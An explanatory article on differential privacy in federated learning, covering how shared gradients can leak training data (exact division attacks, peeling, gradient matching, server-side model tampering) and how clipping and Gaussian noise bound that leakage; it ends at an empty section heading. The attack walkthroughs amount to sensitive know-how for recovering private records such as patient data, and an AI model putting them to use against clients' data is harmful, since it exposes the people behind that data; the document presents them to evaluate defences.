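# Differential privacy for shared gradients in federated learning: why privacy loss grows with each exchange

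## What do clients share in federated learning, and what does differential privacy promise them?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing it over. A central server sends the current model to these parties, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to work out how the model should change and sends back only that change. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from results that draw on that person's data. Engineers meet the limit by adding random noise to the results. The two are hard to combine because training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, the same person's data may be used in many of them, and each further result reveals a little more about that person.

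McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type is good training data for a model that predicts the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages, which is a reason to leave it on the phone. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) report in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that by 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" recogniser. They distinguish this "cross-device" kind, which can involve billions of phones, from a "cross-silo" kind, in which between two and a hundred organisations train a model together.

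### One round of training

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Training takes small steps the other way. In round t the server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current parameters wₜ. In the simplest scheme, federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), client k then computes a single gradient gₖ, the average over its nₖ training examples, and sends it back. The server weights each gradient by the client's share of the data and takes one step:

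wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here n is the total number of examples that the round's clients hold, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

The result is the same if each client takes the gradient step itself and the server averages the resulting models. McMahan and colleagues let each client take several steps before the server averages, and called this federated averaging (FedAvg). A phone with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of 50 takes 60 steps before it sends an update. The update is the change in its model, which equals −η times the sum of the 60 gradients, each computed at a slightly different model. In their experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD. They wanted to save bandwidth, but fewer rounds also give an attacker fewer messages to collect.

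How often one person's data is used in training depends heavily on the setting. Avent and colleagues put a typical project on phones at 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. The pool of phones is so large that any one of them will probably take part once. If ten hospitals train together for 1,000 rounds and all take part every time, a patient's record can contribute to 1,000 updates. An exposure occurs each time a potential attacker receives a quantity that depends on a given person's data, so the phone's owner has perhaps one exposure, while the patient has 1,000.

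### Who can see what

| Observer | What reaches them |
|---|---|
| Whoever controls the server | Every client's update in every round, and every version of the model |
| Another client | The current model, in each round in which that client takes part |
| Engineers and analysts | Whatever the system releases to them, possibly model versions from several training runs |
| Users of the finished model | Its predictions, or its parameters too if they fully control the device it runs on |

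The table follows Avent and colleagues. They also distinguish honest-but-curious observers, who follow the protocol but study what they receive, from malicious ones, who tamper with training. *Belt and Braces*, a survey of federated learning with differential privacy, adds eavesdroppers on the network.

Clients can sometimes work out each other's gradients from the models the server sends them. Suppose only two hospitals take part and use FedSGD. The first receives wₜ and then wₜ₊₁. If it knows the learning rate η and both data sizes, it can subtract one model from the other, remove its own gradient's contribution, and recover the second hospital's gradient exactly. With a thousand clients, the same calculation gives only an average of the other clients' gradients.

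McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never hold more information than the data behind it, and generally holds much less. But it can still reveal private data. In their example, a model takes as input a list of which words occur in a text, and the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Recovering training data from a gradient, called gradient inversion, is harder with larger neural networks but works on some of them. Plain federated learning therefore keeps raw data with the clients but gives no formal guarantee about what the updates leak.

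### The definition

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes the guarantee as a promise from whoever holds the data to each person in it that allowing the use of their data will not affect them, whatever other information is available. Taken literally, that promise would make the data useless, so the formal definition allows a small effect and quantifies it. If the same randomised procedure is run on two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data, every possible outcome must have nearly the same probability in both runs.

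In symbols, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Two datasets are neighbouring if adding or removing one unit of data turns one into the other. The inequality must hold in both directions, since either dataset can be D. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and when ε and δ are both 0, the output cannot depend on anybody's data.

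Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the definition with an old survey technique. In a survey about illegal drug use, each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth. On tails they flip again and answer "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. A drug user then says "yes" with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so each answer satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. A single "yes" is only weak evidence of drug use, but the total can still be used to estimate how common it is. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 500 answered at random, and about 250 of those said "yes" by chance. That leaves about 150 "yes" answers among the 500 truthful ones, or 30%.

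The parameter ε has a direct reading in terms of betting odds. Take an attacker who knows every record in a dataset except Anna's and wants to find out whether hers is there. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds by the probability of that output with Anna's record, divided by its probability without. When δ = 0 the definition caps this ratio at e^ε:

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

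At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, so a suspicion of 50% can rise to at most 73% or fall to no less than 27%. A suspicion of 10% can rise to 23%. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. Ted calculates that at ε = 5 the same 10% suspicion can become 94%. These are limits for the worst possible output and a very well-informed attacker, and a typical output moves the odds less.

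The δ allows for rare outputs that break the e^ε limit. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset, because a procedure that publishes each person's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, satisfies the formula even with ε = 0. With a million people and a δ of one in a million, that procedure would expose one person on average.

### What counts as one unit

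The formula protects whatever unit of data "neighbouring" datasets are defined to differ by, and someone has to choose that unit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, names two common choices, a single training example or everything that one user contributed. Suppose a person has 500 messages in the training data and the guarantee is ε = 0.01 per message. An attacker learns almost nothing about whether a particular message is there. For all 500 together, however, the guarantee limits the attacker's odds only to e^(500 × 0.01) = e^5, or about 148 to 1 if they started even. Odds that high would be enough to tell whether the person took part.

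For federated learning, Avent and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing all the records of one client. This works well on phones, where each client is mostly one person. It works badly for hospitals, because it is usually the patient who needs hiding, and hiding an entire hospital's participation takes much more noise. Some data also belong to more than one person. An email, for example, has a sender and several recipients, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes both a simple rule that assigns each email to its sender alone and a more demanding one that assigns it to several people. For synthetic data, the paper recommends protecting users or larger units whenever possible, though very large units make privacy much harder to achieve.

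### Sensitivity and privacy loss

How much noise a result needs depends on how far one unit can move it. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest distance between f(D) and f(D′) over all neighbouring datasets:

Δf = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖

A count of blue-eyed people has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. A sum of gradients has no such limit, because a single unusual example can produce a very large gradient. Federated systems impose a limit by scaling down any contribution longer than a maximum length C, called the clipping norm. They then add noise in proportion to C.

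While ε is a worst case over all outputs, the privacy loss describes the output that actually came out:

L(o) = ln( P[A(D) = o] / P[A(D′) = o] )

For continuous noise, densities replace probabilities. Because the output o is random, L is also a random variable. Ted's *The privacy loss random variable* gives the example of a count of blue-eyed people. The true count is 1,000, and the attacker is unsure whether it is 1,000 or 1,001. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that decay exponentially, with its scale set so that ε = ln 3. A published figure of 999 is three times as likely if the count is 1,000 as if it is 1,001, so the attacker's odds in favour of the true count triple. A figure of 1,000.5 is equally likely under both counts, so the odds don't change. A figure of 1,003 triples the odds in favour of the wrong count, so the privacy loss is negative.

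With Laplace noise, the loss in this example never exceeds ln 3. With Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped kind that federated training mostly uses, sufficiently extreme outputs have an arbitrarily large loss. At a variance of 3, the loss exceeds ln 3 in about 5% of runs. Most of these runs exceed it only slightly, and the exact δ, which weights each run by how far it exceeds ln 3, is about 0.011. People often explain δ as "the probability that something goes wrong", which is a fair first approximation but overstates it about fivefold here. The logarithm in the definition turns a product of many probability ratios into a sum, which is convenient for repeated releases.

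Differential privacy is closed under post-processing, which means that anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the data, is also differentially private. For any function h and set S, h(A(D)) lands in S exactly when A(D) lands in T, the set of outputs that h maps into S, and the guarantee already covers T. A server can therefore average noisy updates, build a model from them and publish it under the original ε and δ. The same guarantee holds however long an attacker analyses the model and however much computing power they use. A fresh gradient from a client is not covered by this property, because computing it uses the data again.

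### Why the noise goes on the gradients

A seemingly simpler method, output perturbation, trains the model normally and adds noise once, to the finished parameters. The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, which is how far one person's data can move those parameters. If the error, plotted against the parameters, forms a single bowl (a convex problem) and the bowl is steep enough, removing one example shifts its lowest point by a distance that can be bounded in advance. A neural network's error has many valleys, and adding or removing one example may tip training into a different one. *Belt and Braces* describes the resulting sensitivity as large or even unbounded, with severe damage to the model once the noise is scaled to match it.

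Objective perturbation adds a random term to the error function before training starts. It also has trouble with deep networks, because their error functions are hard to write in the explicit form the method needs. Randomising the training data instead protects more than necessary and usually produces a poor model. Gradient perturbation adds noise at every step. Mohammadi, Bai and colleagues (2021) note in *Differential Privacy Meets Federated Learning under Communication Constraints* that it works for non-convex problems where output and objective perturbation do not, and that it has become the prevailing method. It needs a bound only on what each unit adds to one step, and clipping provides that bound whatever the shape of the error function.

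In federated learning, there is a second reason to add noise during training, and it would probably be enough on its own. Noise added to the finished model protects against people who see only that model. By then, other clients have received the intermediate models and the server has seen all the updates. If noise is added in each round before observers see the result, every intermediate model is protected, and so is the final one, because post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee. Whether this also protects against the server depends on who adds the noise. However, T rounds then produce T noisy releases, each with its own privacy loss, whereas output perturbation produces only one.

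### What the promise leaves out

Differential privacy still allows people to learn things about you. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has harmed him, and the insurer has learned more about his health, but differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

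Differential privacy therefore compares what an attacker concludes with your data in the dataset to what the same attacker would have concluded with your data left out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this a posterior-to-posterior comparison. Comparing beliefs before and after the study would be a different test, and any informative study would fail it. The before-and-after comparison worked for Anna's attacker above only because that attacker already knew everybody else's data and was asking only whether her record was there.

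For a keyboard model, this means that the model can still learn common phrases, popular slang and the habits of a whole town. If the privacy unit is the user, a secret that only one user typed should have almost no influence on the result. A secret that forty people in a group chat typed has weaker protection, since removing one of them leaves thirty-nine copies. Some vendors promise more. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible, and it has published guidelines to help organisations judge such claims. A positive ε limits how far the odds can move, for a stated privacy unit and a stated set of releases, but it doesn't make anything impossible.

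## How can an unprotected gradient reveal the data behind it?

In the simplest case, an attacker only has to divide. Take a single artificial neuron that receives three numbers about a hospital patient and predicts how many days the patient will stay. The neuron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias:

z = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃ + b

The gradient lists how the prediction error ℓ changes with each weight and with the bias, all of which affect ℓ only through z. Let r be the rate at which ℓ changes with z. Raising b by a small amount raises z by the same amount, while raising v₁ raises z by x₁ times as much. So

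∂ℓ/∂b = r and ∂ℓ/∂vⱼ = r·xⱼ

Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias gradient returns the input xⱼ exactly, unless r happens to be zero.

Suppose Anna has had two earlier admissions, takes five medicines and smokes, so her record is (2, 5, 1). With weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and a bias of 0.5, the model predicts a stay of 2 days, but she stayed 5. If the error is ½(z − y)², where z is the predicted stay and y is the true stay, then its derivative with respect to z is r = 2 − 5 = −3. Her hospital sends a weight gradient of (−6, −15, −3) and a bias gradient of −3, and the server divides the first by the second to get (2, 5, 1). It can then run that record through its own copy of the model to get the prediction of 2, and subtract the bias gradient of −3 to find that she stayed 5 days.

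*A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) credits Phong and colleagues with discovering this. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved that it works for any fully connected layer (one in which every neuron receives every input), regardless of the network's other layers. If that layer comes first, its input is the raw data.

### What averaging does

Clients usually average the gradients of a batch of examples before sending anything. Suppose the hospital's batch also contains Ben, who has no earlier admissions, takes one medicine and smokes, so his record is (0, 1, 1). The model predicts a stay of 1 day, but he went home at once, so his r is +1. The averaged weight gradient is (−3, −7, −1) and the averaged bias gradient is −1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (3, 7, 1), which looks like an ordinary patient's record but matches neither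 Anna's nor Ben's.

In general, the division returns a weighted sum of the batch's inputs, where each example's weight is its r divided by the sum of all the r's. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative. Here they are 1.5 for Anna and −0.5 for Ben.

A real layer has many neurons, and most networks apply a function called a ReLU to each one, which passes z on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. An example that doesn't activate a neuron contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. Each neuron's gradient therefore mixes a different subset of the batch, and if only one example activates a neuron, division recovers that example exactly.

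An attacker can isolate only a limited number of examples this way. Each neuron draws a flat boundary through the space of possible records, and only records at the outer corners of the batch can be alone on one side of it. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) showed that for several kinds of random data with a fixed number of features, the share of such records shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. The limit is tightest for records with few features, which for a while made tabular data look safer than images.

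### Recovering whole batches exactly

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got past this limit by subtraction. If another neuron responds only to Anna's record, the server can recover that record and compute what it contributed to every other neuron's gradient. Subtracting that contribution from the mixture above leaves a weight gradient proportional to (0, 1, 1) and a bias gradient proportional to 1, and dividing the first by the second gives Ben's record. Each recovered record may let the server recover others in the same way.

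Subtracting a patient who doesn't exist would corrupt every later step of the attack, so the server first tests each candidate record. Because the attack is designed for networks that sort inputs into classes, the server can try every possible class label and check whether the record would have produced the bias gradient it observed. A genuine record fits with its true label, which lets the server reject mixtures, since they don't fit with any label.

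The table gives the average share of the batch that a passive (honest-but-curious) server recovered from one FedSGD round.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion-sensor records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

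The paper's headline figure of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 comes from the ImageNet row and depends on several favourable conditions. The network had only two layers, both fully connected, with 1,000 neurons in the first. Few people would choose such a network for photographs. Its weights were still at their random starting values in the experiments, although the abstract describes it as "honestly trained". Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg, and networks whose first layer is not fully connected, to future work.

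The attack fails abruptly on larger batches because it runs out of neurons that respond to only one of the remaining examples. In one batch of 256, it recovered 61 images over five passes (17, 18, 13, 10 and 3) and then stalled. The images it found early were unusual, often much darker than the rest. If the same is true of medical records, patients with unusual histories would be the most exposed.

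A server that tampers with the model can recover more of the data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi chose the biases so that a suitable number of examples activated each neuron, and recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images, again from a single round.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a malicious server and concentrates on the problem of the imaginary patient. A person can often see that a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but can't tell by looking at (3, 7, 1). The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights and a different bias, so that the neurons' boundaries cut the data into parallel slices. Subtracting the rescaled gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the records in the slice between them. The server also changes the weights of the last layer from round to round. This changes the direction of a slice's gradient if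 the slice holds two records, because their mixture changes, but not if it holds one. The server can therefore certify that it has isolated a record, and it keeps subdividing the slices that fail the test.

On 2,048 records from a US census survey, the 2026 attack recovered every record in 11 rounds with no false ones. The same group's 2025 attack needed 20 rounds, even with its search setting tuned to the data. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart. The 2026 attack takes several rounds and needs a client that computes one gradient over its whole dataset each time. It therefore shows what a determined attacker running the server could do with a cooperative client, rather than what a single message reveals.

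### Searching for data that fits

Networks for images usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and the simple division no longer returns the picture itself. An attacker can search for it instead, a method known as gradient matching. The attacker starts with random noise of the right size, computes the gradient that this fake image would produce, and compares it with the gradient g that the client sent. They then adjust every pixel slightly to bring the two closer, and repeat this, often thousands of times:

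x̂ = the x′ that minimises D(∇ℓ(x′, y′), g) + λR(x′)

Here D measures how far apart the two gradients are, and y′ is the label. R penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

For a single image, the label is usually easy to find from the gradient. In the last layer of a typical classifier, the bias gradient for each class is the probability the model gave to that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. If the model gives 0.2 to "cat", 0.5 to "dog" and 0.3 to "horse", and the picture shows a dog, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), where the only negative entry marks the true class.

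*Deep Leakage from Gradients*, by Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), made gradient matching well known. Its attack recovered images of up to 64 × 64 pixels, in batches of up to eight, from the gradients of a small network called LeNet. Geiping and colleagues pointed out that this network was unusually easy to attack because it had smooth activation functions and random weights. The same kind of search failed completely when they tried it on a trained ResNet, a deeper and more realistic network.

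They changed D to compare only the directions of the two gradients, because the length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, and replaced the search algorithm with one better suited to networks with ReLUs. This let them recover recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained network of 152 layers, one image at a time. The quality varied widely. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan showed almost nothing usable. When they used the averaged gradient of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what was in the picture.

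Later attacks also use knowledge of what images normally look like. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to clean up the blurred output of existing attacks. This raised the reconstructions' perceptual similarity to the originals by up to 46%. The attacker needs training images similar to the originals, which may be easy to find for faces but hard to find for rare medical scans.

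An attack can, however, produce a sharp picture without using the client's gradient. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that searches through the outputs of a ready-made image generator, but gave it random noise in place of the gradient. It still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, because it had the label and the generator filled in the other details. Carletti and colleagues measured how closely their reconstructions matched the true images, so their gain is real, but an attacker without the originals cannot tell which details came from the client.

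### How realistic are the attacks?

Most of these results come from one gradient on one batch. In FedAvg, the client takes many steps before it sends an update, which makes the attacker's task harder. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* that the server doesn't see the intermediate models on which the client computed its gradients, or which examples were in each batch. The labels also vary from step to step as the model changes.

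Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, tried nine attacks under such conditions. In their easier setting, 100 clients held about 500 small images each and trained on them once, in batches of 10. *Deep Leakage* produced disordered patterns. Geiping and colleagues' method produced some vaguely recognisable pictures, but when each client had ten times as much data, it produced only blocks of colour.

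*Robbing the Fed*, an attack by Fowl and colleagues, did work. The server inserts extra fully connected layers in front of the model, which separate images by brightness using much the same slicing as the verifiable attack. Larger batches and more local training hardly affected the attack. But a ResNet that reached 86% accuracy in normal training failed to converge with the extra layers in place, which Zhu and colleagues consider a serious limit on the attack. This failure would protect clients much less if the server inserted the layers for one round and then removed them.

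Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack, mainly on an 18-layer ResNet. They consider gradient matching the most practical because it requires no tampering with the model and no extra data, but its results were poor. Attacks that use generators depended too heavily on favorable conditions, such as a suitable collection of images or an outdated activation function. Attacks that alter the model worked well, and *Robbing the Fed* recovered at least 60 of 64 images in a single batch. However, Guo and colleagues argue that clients can easily detect such alterations.

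These evaluations are inconclusive. Guo and colleagues define exact, formula-based attacks as requiring a malicious server, so their conclusion doesn't cover the passive attack of 2026. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no existing attack can effectively breach client data in realistic settings, but they report an exception. When they cut each client's data to about 50 images and used a small fully connected network, a gradient-matching attack recovered high-quality pictures. That network reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so an image project would be unlikely to choose it.

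Dimitrov and colleagues had already found much the same with a convolutional network. Their attack simulates the client's entire local training and adjusts the fake images until the simulated update matches the real one. Each client held 50 images of handwritten characters and took 100 training steps, going through the images ten times in batches of 5. The attack recovered more than 45% of the images, compared with less than 10% for an earlier method. The main experiments used an untrained network, and the attacker knew how many images each client had and how the client trained on them.

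### What makes the difference

Local steps alone seem to protect less than the sceptical studies suggest. In a test where the attacker already knew how many images had each label, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 9% of small colour images after one pass through the client's data and 59% after ten. They think reusing each image gave the attacker more information. Recovery fell to 12% when the client used batches of one image and took 500 steps. The amount of data behind an update probably matters more, since the attacks that succeeded without tampering targeted updates computed from 50 images, while those that failed targeted updates computed from hundreds.

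Reconstructions are also more accurate when the server has the client's training settings. Guo and colleagues scored reconstructions on a scale where 1 means identical to the original. After five passes through the client's data in batches of 16, the score was 0.53 when the server could simulate the client's training exactly, and 0.13 when it treated the update as a single gradient. In many systems the server sets the batch size and number of steps, so the higher score is often the relevant one.

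Evidence conflicts on how a network's architecture affects gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues found that extra depth hardly reduced the quality of their reconstructions. Guo and colleagues ran the same attack and found that a single image was harder to recover from a 50-layer network than a batch of 64 from an 18-layer one. The condition for exact recovery is much clearer, since the passive attack needs a fully connected layer at the front of the network. Such networks are rare for photographs but common for tables of data, including hospitals' clinical records and banks' financial records.

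Gradient matching also worked worse on trained models in Guo and colleagues' tests, because different examples then produce more similar gradients. The untrained networks used in many experiments therefore make the attack easier, but they also occur in practice. At least one participant has to compute gradients on the untrained network in the first round, and when ten hospitals train together, all ten may do so.

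The added danger from a malicious server depends on whether clients inspect the model. Extra layers are easy to find. The verifiable attack doesn't change the architecture, and Diana and colleagues describe ways to make the later layers look normal, but a first layer with a thousand identical rows of weights should still be noticeable on inspection. Their threat model assumes that clients don't inspect the model, which is plausible for phone users but less so for a hospital with its own engineers.

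For a client that sends a single gradient, larger batches are the simplest precaution, since both exact recovery and gradient matching get worse as batches grow. When a client takes many local steps, larger batches can instead make recovery easier, probably because the attacker has fewer steps to simulate. In Dimitrov and colleagues' ten-pass test, recovery rose from 12% with batches of one to 63% with batches of ten. Even for a single gradient, the batch size needed for safety has kept rising. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that the best passive method for exact recovery handled batches of about 25 examples in 2024 and about 65 in 2025, before their own reached 128. A server can also store updates and attack them later with better methods. Geiping and colleagues concluded in 2020 that provable differential privacy was the only remaining way to guarantee security, and later evaluations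 have not established another.

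## How do clipping and noise protect a single gradient?

The usual way to make a gradient differentially private is the Gaussian mechanism. It starts with clipping: any contribution longer than the clipping norm C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while shorter ones stay as they are. The clipped contributions go into a sum, and every coordinate of the sum receives its own random draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC:

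clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

o = Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + σC·Z

Here Z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per parameter, and σ is the noise multiplier. Each gᵢ is the contribution of one privacy unit. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) uses this form for differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which repeats the procedure at every training step.

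Anna, the patient with two earlier admissions, five medicines and a smoking habit, had a gradient of (−6, −15, −3, −3), with the bias gradient last. Its length is about 16.7, and clipping it to C = 1 gives (−0.36, −0.90, −0.18, −0.18). The server can still divide the first three numbers by the fourth to recover her record, (2, 5, 1), because clipping shrinks all four by the same factor. If the added noise has σ = 1 and the four draws are 0.8, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.5, the server receives (0.44, −1.20, 0.92, 0.32), and the same division gives (1.4, −3.7, 2.9).

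Clipping also changes what the model learns. Ben's gradient had a length of 1.7, so without clipping, Anna's would have changed the model about ten times as much. After clipping, both have length 1, and this distortion makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Why noise alone is not enough

Suppose the hospital skips the clipping and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, which is enough to hide Anna's bias gradient of −3. Another patient has the same record but stayed 302 days instead of 5. The model's error is then −300 and the gradient is (−600, −1500, −300, −300). Noise of 10 hardly changes these numbers, so dividing and rounding still returns (2, 5, 1) almost every time. Whatever noise level the hospital chooses, a long enough stay produces a gradient too large for the noise to hide, so no fixed level of noise gives unclipped gradients a useful guarantee. The patients with the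 most unusual records lose their protection first.

The hospital also has to choose C without looking at the data. If it set C to the length of its longest gradient, the amount of noise would reveal that somebody had an extreme stay.

The protection also depends on what gets clipped. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* that DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging, to limit the influence of any one example. A client that clips only the batch total doesn't get the same protection per example. One extreme patient could reverse the total's direction, which moves the clipped total by 2C rather than C.

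### How much one release gives away

Let S be the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients and v Anna's own, with the largest permitted length, C. The output o is centred on S if she is absent and on S + v if she is present. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities at o:

L = (‖o − S‖² − ‖o − S − v‖²) / (2σ²C²)

If Anna took part, then o − S = v + σC·Z. Substituting this and multiplying out leaves

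L = 1/(2σ²) + z/σ

where z is the part of Z that lies along v, and is a standard normal number. The privacy loss of one release is therefore normally distributed, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. At σ = 1 the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1. At σ = 10 they are 0.005 and 0.1, so a typical output shifts an attacker's odds by about a tenth.

C cancels out because a larger clipping norm increases the signal and the noise in the same proportion. The number of parameters also drops out. Noise at right angles to v has the same distribution whether or not Anna is present, so the attacker can learn nothing about her from it.

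The values of ε and δ follow from the same distribution:

δ = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The first term is the chance that the loss exceeds ε when Anna is present, and the second is e^ε times the same chance when she is absent. Older methods replaced these probabilities with a cruder bound and so added more noise than necessary. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) avoided this by computing them exactly. When δ is one in 100,000, a single release has an ε of about 4.4 at σ = 1 and about 0.34 at σ = 10.

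A more tangible measure is how often an attacker can guess correctly whether Anna took part. Give the attacker S and v, and let a fair coin decide whether her gradient goes in. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, show that this is exactly as hard as looking at one number and deciding whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on 1/σ. The best rule is to guess "present" when L is positive. If Anna is present, L is positive whenever z is above −1/(2σ), and the case where she is absent mirrors this. The attacker is therefore right with probability

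Φ(1/(2σ))

This is about 69% at σ = 1 and 52% at σ = 10, and no other analysis of the same output can do better. Dong and colleagues call a gap of 0.5 between the two centres reasonably private, a gap of 1 borderline and a gap of 3 basically non-private. For a single release, those gaps correspond to noise multipliers of 2, 1 and about 0.33.

### Why it is easier to check a record than to find one

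A success rate of 69% doesn't mean that an attacker can recover 69% of Anna's record, because the noise can be much larger than her gradient. Each parameter receives its own draw of noise, so the noise vector has length about σC√d, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters and σ = 1, that is 1,000 times C, while Anna's gradient has length at most C. The noisy gradient is therefore almost at right angles to the true one, and a gradient-matching attack matches mostly noise.

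An attacker who already has a candidate record faces only part of this noise. They compute the candidate's gradient and measure how far the message extends in that direction. If the candidate is right, the signal is C and the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ however large the model is.

The attacker could try this on every possible record, but each added candidate is another chance for a wrong record to score highest. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates whose gradients point in unrelated directions, and divide each score by σC. The wrong candidates' scores are then standard normal numbers, and the highest is typically about 3.9. The true candidate's score averages 1/σ. At σ = 1 that average is 1, and about 1,600 wrong candidates score higher than that, although the true candidate's score would be quite useful if the attacker were checking only that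 record.

Experiments also show that reconstruction needs far weaker noise. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker the noisy gradient from every training step and every record except one, then ran a gradient-matching search for the missing record. The search began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on small colour photographs. A better attack might work at lower values, so a guarantee has to cover every possible attack.

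### A limit on reconstruction

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proposed such a guarantee, called reconstruction robustness. Their attacker knows the training method and every record except the target. What the attacker knows about the target beforehand takes the form of a probability distribution over possible records. A procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust for that distribution if no attack can come within an error of η of the true record with probability above γ:

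P[error(true record, guess) ≤ η] ≤ γ

Balle and colleagues regard the choice of error measure and threshold as a policy question. They give the example of a photograph with a car in it, where a legible number plate may be a serious breach even if the rest of the picture is wrong.

The limit also depends on κ, the success rate of the best attacker who never sees the output. For a four-digit PIN with all values equally likely, κ is 1 in 10,000. If training had left out the user who typed the PIN, the output would contain nothing about it, so an attacker who saw the output would still succeed with probability at most κ. When δ = 0, including the user makes any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, so the limit is γ = κe^ε.

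Gaussian noise has no such fixed cap, and the limit takes a different form. It uses ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which equals 1/(2σ²) for one Gaussian release:

γ = exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²), provided that ρ < ln(1/κ)

For the PIN at σ = 10, the first square root is √9.21 = 3.035 and the second is √0.005 = 0.071. The square of their difference is about 8.79, so γ is about 0.00015. After one release, the best possible attacker finds the PIN with probability 0.015%, compared with 0.01% for a random guess.

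The value of ρ depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Balle and colleagues replace one record with another, which can move the sum by 2C and would put the figure at 0.023%. Leaving the record out instead gives the smaller figure and matches the formula that Hayes and colleagues use, which has T/(2σ²) in place of ρ for T releases.

| Noise multiplier σ | Best guess about membership, from even odds | Limit on recovering a four-digit PIN |
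|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.015% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.44% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 7.2% |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | none |

In the second row, an attacker can guess fairly well who took part but has less than one chance in 200 of finding the PIN. The gap is even wider for records with many unknown numbers. Suppose the attacker knows only that a record of 3,072 numbers, the size of a small colour photograph, lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, and succeeds by coming within 0.5 of it. Then ln(1/κ) is about 2,100, and the formula sets some limit on the attacker's chance of success for any σ above roughly 0.015. Real attackers know what photographs look like, so their κ is much larger and the limit on their success is weaker.

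For a secret with only two possible values, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, the advantage mostly disappears. The two values could produce gradients that point in opposite directions, 2C apart, and at σ = 1 an attacker could guess the value correctly 84% of the time. The limit is also an average over the random noise, so a rare output can reveal more.

### A reconstruction despite local differential privacy

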